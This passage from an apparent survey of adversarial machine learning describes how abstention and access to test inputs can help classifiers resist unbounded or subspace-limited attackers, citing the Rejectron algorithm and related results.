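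Access to the test images can help even against an attacker with no limit on how much it can change them. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, describes Rejectron, an algorithm that handles test inputs of any kind. It trains a classifier on labelled data, then looks for other classifiers that mostly agree with it on the training inputs but often disagree on the test inputs. It abstains wherever they disagree, because the training data doesn't determine which of them is right. According to Palumbo and colleagues, this approach gives guarantees that neither abstention nor access to the test inputs can provide alone, but it performed poorly with deep networks under a strong attack.

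Whether abstention helps also depends on the attacker's limits. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Balcan and colleagues in which the attacker can change an input's features only within a random subspace. Classifiers that must always answer are provably vulnerable to this attacker, but a classifier that can abstain can resist it. For example, it can give the label of the nearest training example and abstain if that example is too far away.
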